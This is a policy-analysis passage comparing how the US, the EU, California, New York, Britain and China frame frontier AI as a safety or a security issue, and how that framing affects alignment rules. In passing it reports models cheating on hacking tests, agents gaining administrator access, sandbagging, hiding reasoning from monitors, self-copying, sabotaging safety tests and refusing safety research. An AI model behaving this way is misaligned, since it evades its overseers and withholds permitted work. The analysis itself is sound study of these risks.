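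**Protection for whistleblowers** probably suffers most. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, and senators have proposed a similar federal law. NSPM-11 does not mention whistleblowers, and an employee who tells a journalist that a model failed a classified test could face prosecution, however serious the danger. Employees can use secure channels, such as inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, but these do little to warn the public or other researchers.

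The security frame has mainly strengthened the government's power to halt deployment. In June, the US government made Anthropic shut down its latest models, citing the risks that Chinese or Russian intelligence services might get them and that someone might use them for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Officials did not object to how the models behaved on their own. In Hawaii, by contrast, a plaintiff wants a court to pause OpenAI's products there until the company restores a promise to spend 20% of its resources on alignment and safety research, according to Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*.

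NSPM-11 also makes it harder for a developer to stop a model. It directs agencies to prevent companies from disabling or substantially changing, without the government's approval, any AI system the armed forces depend on. Commanders have an obvious reason to want this in wartime, but a developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in such a system would have to persuade officials before switching it off.

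### Racing, weaker standards and secrecy

Abiri calls the belief that countries must give up safety rules to win an AI race the "Regulation Sacrifice", and argues that it fails even as a security policy. A technological lead may not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Clear rules can support innovation by reducing uncertainty and attracting investment. Moving faster also doesn't necessarily make a country safer, because an unregulated race spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons and encourages companies to deploy systems that they can't control.

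Someone who believes in the race could object that if China is only months behind, a rule that takes months to satisfy could make the United States lose its lead. Abiri answers that such a short lead isn't worth permanent damage to safety. This is convincing unless a few months at the right moment would be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believed. The objection also applies only to rules that cause delay, and companies can report an incident or protect a whistleblower without delaying a model.

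The race with China came close to removing American alignment rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed it to avoid losing to China. The moratorium never became law, but if it had, California probably could not have enforced SB 53. The June 2026 order, however, is a poor example of the Regulation Sacrifice, because fear of hackers led the administration to add a check.

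*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) is about military systems. Khlaaf and Myers West contrast today's AI companies with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he suggested a limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. AI has no agreed limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have used the arms race to set the acceptable risk themselves. They call this "safety revisionism" because it keeps terms such as "red-teaming" but drops the engineering standards behind them.

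NSPM-11 is consistent with some of these fears. Small Wars Journal notes that the memorandum kept the language on human accountability but dropped its predecessor's requirements for several layers of review before deployment. Breaking Defense describes the memorandum as a sweeping revision of the Biden administration's safeguards on military AI.

Khlaaf and Myers West's history is too generous to the nuclear establishment. They describe nuclear safety limits as the product of broad democratic deliberation, but the Atomic Energy Commission withheld its advisers' doubts about the Fermi reactor, and the weapons plants judged their own safety until 1988. A numerical limit also requires someone to estimate how often a system will fail, and Anthropic doubts that even its own simulation predicts how its models would behave in the real world. They could fairly answer that the armed forces shouldn't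 rely on a system whose failure rate nobody can estimate. But citing them in support of the lock-in argument is awkward, because they regard "alignment" as one of the vague terms that have displaced proper safety engineering.

The objection about secrecy is that researchers can't find faults in tests, models or incidents they aren't allowed to see. Defenders of classification reply that companies could train their models to pass a published test, and that spies would learn from published results which models to steal. They can also point out that companies restrict research without government involvement. OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation covered, could remove any information that was not already public, and limited METR to thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR also admits that, when drafting and editing its findings, it was conscious that it might discourage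 other companies from inviting investigators in.

Even so, METR published its findings, and Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 break-in so that others could build on its analysis. Neither publication would have been likely if the agents had been taking a classified NSA test. State secrecy would add to the companies' own, and a company can publish its own records but not the government's. Of the three criticisms, this one applies most directly to the arrangements of 2026.

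### The case that the frame helps alignment

In the first half of 2026, the federal government came closest to requiring alignment with NSPM-11, which demands reliable, steerable and controllable systems in national security work. The White House defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. A system is controllable if people can monitor what it does and correct it. The memorandum tells agencies to prioritise research on these properties. It also gave the NSA and the director of national intelligence until early October to submit standard methods for testing the systems they use.

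These demands have some force because agencies can end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. A developer that wants military business therefore has a reason to make its models controllable, and its commercial customers may benefit if it uses the same methods for them. The memorandum doesn't require this, because it covers only national security systems. It also directs agencies to get the newest models to their staff "without delay", which leaves less time for testing.

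When AI is framed as a national security issue, the objectives a model is meant to follow are also the government's. A model that does whatever a commander wants is steerable, but its developers may have intended it to refuse some of those requests. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was about who sets such limits. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) criticizes the memorandum for paying only lip service to civil liberties. Most of the technical work is the same whoever sets the limits, because enforcing them requires being able to control the model.

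Security agencies may also build testing capacity that civilian offices couldn't afford. METR spent only six days at OpenAI and accepted no payment, but it needed roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from the company to analyse the records. An agency with its own computers would not need such help from the company it was investigating. NSPM-11 calls for secure computing facilities and a test range for AI, if Congress provides the money. People who can contain a dangerous agent and read through its records could test for deception as well as hacking.

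Protecting model weights helps alignment in two ways. It prevents thieves from running a model without its developer's safeguards or monitoring, and the same defences may keep a misaligned model from escaping. Bonta's complaint says that OpenAI's agents also got administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company, and better internal security would have made this harder. NSPM-11 offers companies threat intelligence, help vetting staff, and joint exercises in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Vetting staff does nothing about a misaligned model, but the exercises could help if they test whether a model can get out as well as whether an attacker can get in.

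Another argument for the security frame is political. If the realistic alternative was no federal action, even a narrow review is an improvement. Supporters of the broad safety agenda of 2023 and 2024 lost most of their big fights. Trump rescinded Biden's order. Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, vetoed an ambitious state bill, SB 1047, in 2024. He signed a successor the next year, but only after its sponsor had softened it to overcome industry resistance. KQED cites a Future of Life Institute finding that four leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or dropped voluntary commitments to stop work on models that came close to certain dangers.

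This argument is strong for Washington in early 2026 but weaker elsewhere. California's SB 53, the softened successor to SB 1047, covers deception and models used in-house, and it came from the agenda that had supposedly failed. After July, the Hugging Face attack also gave politicians a concrete reason to care about misaligned models. A federal safety bill that was hopeless in 2025 might have had a better chance by the autumn of 2026.

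### Where the frame stops

The security frame supports alignment policy when a misaligned model behaves like an attacker or when the government itself depends on the model, because officials then already have reasons to want containment, monitoring and a way to shut the system down. It narrows policy most for failures that look like ordinary work. Suppose a company uses a model to help train its successor, and the model writes safety tests that are slightly too easy. The model enters no system without permission and gives nothing to a foreign power. Neither a hacking benchmark nor a check on who has access to the weights would reveal the problem.

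Premise 5 is therefore about half right. Tools built against adversaries can stop some misaligned behaviour, sometimes better than the alternatives, but they are poor at explaining it or finding it before it turns into an attack. Part of this gap would be easy to close. Agents on a hacking exercise produce a record of everything they try, and in 2026 investigators got some of their best evidence about how models behave when a task can't be done honestly from such records. The NSA's testers could check the same kind of record for signs that a model had gone beyond its instructions, without building a new test or asking Congress for new powers.

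## Is the frame the cause? Rival explanations and other jurisdictions

A government that disliked regulation, listened to companies and had just seen a model break into computers might have written much the same order in June 2026 without any security frame. The American record alone can't rule this out. But other governments faced the same models from the same few companies, and several started by defining the problem differently.

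### Four other explanations

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Party and ideology | Policy changes when another party takes office | One government reversing itself, or opposed parties acting alike |
| Industry interests | Rules shrink where large companies object | Costly measures against a leading company |
| The danger itself | Officials respond to whichever harm has just become visible | Governments that face the same danger acting on different harms |
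| Choice of a persuasive frame | People who want rules turn to security language where other arguments have failed | Security language being just as common where governments were already willing to regulate |

Party politics explains the change in U.S. AI policy in 2025 better than the change in 2026. Trump rescinded Biden's AI order as soon as he took office in 2025, but he set up a review of his own in 2026, when the party in the White House had not changed.

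Industry had a visible effect on that review. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, notes that officials reportedly edited the order in response to companies' concerns. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his White House job in March, reportedly helped persuade Trump in May to hold back the order, then dropped his opposition once officials had shortened the review. Industry pressure explains the length of the review but not its subject, and the export directive that made Anthropic withdraw its newest models is hard to describe as a favour to the industry.

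The danger itself explains the order's focus on hacking better than the national security frame does. Anthropic's Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April because it was so good at hacking, and they responded with a hacking test. If the first frightening model had designed pathogens instead, the order might well have contained a biological benchmark. But the alarm over Mythos is a weaker explanation for why the order left out every other danger, since Commerce's testers already knew how to look for others.

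The last explanation is the hardest to separate from lock-in because both predict the same pattern. People who want AI rules will use the security frame mostly with governments that would otherwise refuse, so those governments will have few alignment rules whether or not the frame does any harm. Comparing patients who took a drug with patients who didn't raises a similar problem, since sicker patients are more likely to have taken it.

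Suppose 100 governments are willing to regulate AI and 100 are reluctant. Willing governments pass alignment rules 80% of the time, whether AI is framed as a safety issue or a security issue. Reluctant ones pass them 10% of the time under the safety frame and 20% under the security frame. Campaigners know this, so they use the security frame with 90 of the reluctant governments and 10 of the willing ones.

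| Governments that pass alignment rules | Under a security frame | Under a safety frame |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to regulate | 8 of 10 | 72 of 90 |
| Reluctant to regulate | 18 of 90 | 1 of 10 |
| All | 26 of 100 | 73 of 100 |

In this example, the security frame prevents no rules and doubles the chance that a reluctant government adopts them. Anyone who saw only the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the frame had prevented nearly two thirds of the rules. A fair test would compare governments that were about equally willing to regulate to begin with.

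### The European Union

The EU's AI Act grew out of product safety law and the protection of fundamental rights. Much of it treats an AI system like a lift or a medical device, whose maker must show that it meets certain requirements before selling it. The requirements are strictest for "high-risk" uses such as hiring. The Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which remain the responsibility of member states, and gives no intelligence agency a role like the NSA's.

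The Act nevertheless covers loss of control. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European Commission's AI Office, a civilian body, supervises compliance.

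These duties took effect in August 2025, ten months before Trump's order. They fit the lock-in argument well, since a government that began with a safety frame adopted binding rules on loss of control. They also show that a safety frame can cover hackers and weapons, so Washington didn't need a security frame to address those threats.

The rules on high-risk uses have fared worse. Most were due to apply in August 2026, but amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. Companies now have until December 2027 to comply for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, and until August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

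No security agency pushed safety aside in the EU. European leaders had been talking about lighter rules since the Paris summit of February 2025, where, according to ORF Middle East, they announced more investment in AI and less regulation for developers. Industry interests therefore explain the delay best, though the 2024 European elections had also moved Parliament to the right. Those interests might even explain why the high-risk rules were delayed and the frontier rules were not. Thousands of European companies would have had to follow the high-risk rules, whereas most developers subject to the frontier rules are American.

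### California and New York

An American state can't conduct foreign policy or run an intelligence service, but it has broad powers to protect consumers and public safety. California's legislators more or less had to describe frontier AI in terms of those powers. In this case the venue preceded the frame, which is the reverse of the order the lock-in argument assumes.

California's SB 53 imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, covering safety frameworks, in-house models and incident reports. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act is similar because Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on bringing it closer to California's law before she signed it in December 2025. But it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's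 usual 15 days, and it creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

The danger itself can't fully explain why California's law covers deception while the federal order covers only hacking, since both deal with the same models. Timing accounts for a little of the difference, because California passed its law before Mythos existed. Party explains more, since Democrats run both states. Industry pressure explains why California's law is weaker than the bill its governor vetoed the year before.

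The federal government has tried to override such laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, citing both a race with adversaries and the burden on companies of following fifty sets of rules. The Justice Department then joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury. In early June 2026 members of Congress from both parties released a draft bill that would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws.

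If officials had mainly wanted to clear the way for security agencies, California's frontier law would have been a more obvious target than Colorado's discrimination law. Ideology and industry pressure explain the Colorado case better, since the administration dislikes discrimination laws of this kind and a leading developer had already sued. But party alone doesn't explain the fight over state laws, because in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's moratorium on those laws from a budget bill.

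### Britain changes a name

Britain offers the closest thing to a direct test of whether a security label changes what an organisation does, because the same institute, with many of the same people, has worked under both a "safety" name and a "security" name.

In November 2023, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the AI Safety Institute, which was not a regulator. Its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the extreme risk of humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists the institute's four subjects as misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of AI systems, and loss of control.

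On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the new Labour government, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, which other parts of the department would handle. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the interior ministry. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

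Critics expected the UK AI Safety Institute's work to narrow. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute treated a partnership with the defence ministry's laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to military and intelligence uses of AI.

The Center for AI Policy wrongly expected the institute to deal only with harms that have a clear perpetrator. *Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published three months after the renaming, lists "autonomous systems" as one of six areas of risk. The institute planned to test whether models underperform on purpose when they notice a test, hide their reasoning from monitors, or sabotage alignment research. It also planned to measure how inclined models are to preserve themselves or get around controls, and it had already built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself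 across the internet.

Since setting out its agenda, the AI Security Institute has published results. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models, working as coding assistants in a simulated AI company, would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed case of sabotage, though two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with safety research. In July 2026 the institute published early findings from attempts to defeat the monitors that AI companies use internally. It also reported finding cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability, so its testers were learning about models' behaviour from tests of their skill.

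The resources grew too. The AI Safety Institute had 23 technical researchers a few months after its founding, and the renamed AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It also leads a fund that has given more than £27 million to over 60 alignment projects, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. That money came from a coalition that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the Canadian government, so it isn't a measure of British spending. The institute doesn't expect to run a similar round in 2026.

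In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists this beside £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes. Work on alignment and loss of control almost certainly grew after the renaming, but none of these figures shows how the institute divides its money between alignment and misuse, so that work's share of the total may have risen or fallen.

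The work on bias disappeared, as Kyle had announced. The label seems to have changed which of the original safety topics counted as serious, and loss of control still counted.

By late 2026 it had become the government's main theme. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute wrote to Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The next day, 30 November, Burnham called for an international agreement with four parts. The first is that AI does what people want and that they can tell when it goes wrong and step in. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists the others as openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI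 away from people who would misuse it.

By then, the institute had also moved from the science department to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*. Despite the institute's security name, the government had not moved it to the defence ministry or an intelligence agency, although its interim director used to be the chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA.

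The frame may have more influence over the legal tools. In October ministers said they would explore using a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that escape human oversight, and would look at how to report near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) leaves the details open. The bill's main duties fall on organisations that might be attacked, such as hospitals and data centres. A developer might not have to report under such a law that its model had deceived it in an internal test, unless Parliament added a duty for developers.

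Party politics explains little of this. The Conservatives chose the "safety" label and Labour chose "security", roughly the reverse of what an American would expect. Two other explanations remain plausible. The first is that worry about loss of control grew as the models improved, which would have protected the research whatever the institute was called. The second is that Kyle may have chosen the new name to please Washington without disturbing the scientists' work. He announced it three days after Vice President Vance dismissed safety at the Paris summit.

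The British case doesn't refute the lock-in argument, which is about early frames. Britain framed AI as a safety issue first, and its institute already had a remit and staff for work on loss of control when the label changed to security. If early choices last, we would expect that research to survive. The institute also can't order companies to do anything, so its record shows what happened to research under a security label, but not what would happen to binding rules.

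### One word in China

Chinese uses the same word, *ānquán*, for safety and security. Since 2023, anyone who offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion has had to pass an *ānquán* assessment and file details of the service's algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since September 2025, services have also had to label AI-generated content. Official guidance discusses loss of control, but the binding rules mostly concern the content that models generate for the public.

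The lock-in argument is hard to apply to China because it assumes two competing frames. Ideology best explains the Chinese rules. The government controlled what people could publish online long before chatbots existed, and it had already made companies file their recommendation algorithms. The danger of AI explains the rules less well, since a deceptive model is as much of a problem in China as in the European Union.

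### What shared words can hide

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that the United States, the EU and China all came to treat AI as a threat and then turned it into three different things to govern. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's 2023 order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative, though they don't state how many. Their software moved a window of 15 words through the texts and recorded which terms appeared together. For each pair of terms they calculated a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

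NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

Here P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. The score is 0 if the terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always appear together. Suppose two terms each appear in 10% of windows and appear together in 5%. They would appear together in 1% by chance, so the score is log₂ 5 divided by log₂ 20, or about 0.54.

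They also looked for the terms with the most links to other well-connected terms, which they treat as a sign of how each government carries out its policy.

| Texts | Terms most closely tied to "safety" | Best-connected terms |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Conformity assessment, notified body (an organisation that certifies products) |
| United States | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Education, employment, finance |
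| China | Stability (0.24), evaluation (0.23) | Generated content, labelling |

On this reading, Europeans certify products, Americans manage risks sector by sector, and the Chinese government keeps public order. If so, a country's existing institutions matter more than the alarm that prompts them to act. This fits much of the history of other technologies, in which officials repeatedly adapted old statutes and lists to new problems.

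The evidence is stronger for the EU than for the United States, however. In the EU texts, "health" and "safety" appear together in 715 windows, so that result is solid. In the American texts, "robustness" appears in only 15 windows. A 15-word window that moves one word at a time passes over each word 15 times, so the texts apparently use "robustness" and "reliability" only once each. The two terms that are supposed to define American thinking about safety may therefore come from a single sentence.

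Guo and Zhang conclude that Chinese policy dissolves the distinction between technical safety and national security, but their method could not have found a distinction because it counts *ānquán*, which means both "safety" and "security", as one term. Even in the EU texts, which have separate words, "security" is the second-closest term to "safety".

They acknowledge that official texts may differ from practice and that their results capture only one period. American policy has already changed. The 2023 order named in their corpus lapsed in January 2025, and by June 2026 federal policy on frontier models centred on a classified hacking test rather than education, employment or finance. If a deep American tradition had produced the earlier pattern, the pattern should not have changed so quickly. A change of president is a simpler explanation, at least for the end of Biden's approach.

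### Six governments and six explanations

There are six cases (Washington, Brussels, Sacramento, Albany, London and Beijing) and six possible explanations (the frame, its four rivals and existing institutions), most of which could be at work at once. With so few cases, judging any one of them differently can change the overall result. Britain, for example, is a good counterexample to lock-in if it is counted as a government with a security frame, but a supporting case if it is counted as one that began with safety.

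The cases also aren't independent. New York's governor modelled her state's law on California's, Britain announced a new name for its AI institute just after an American vice president mocked the old one, and all six governments watched the same models improve. Adding more countries would add less evidence than it seems if they copy their rules from Brussels or Washington.

The outcomes are also hard to compare. California has binding rules on deception, Britain has a large research programme but no such rules, and China has binding rules on a mostly different subject. Ranking the three by how much they do for alignment requires weighing research against legal duties.

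Changes within a single organisation are more informative, because the country, the companies and many of the staff stay the same. The best existing test is the British institute's change of name in February 2025. The institute could improve this test by publishing what it spent on alignment, control and misuse in each year since 2023. If the share for alignment and control fell after the change and stayed low as worry about those risks grew, the new name would be a plausible cause. If the share held steady or rose, it would be hard to argue that the name had harmed that research.
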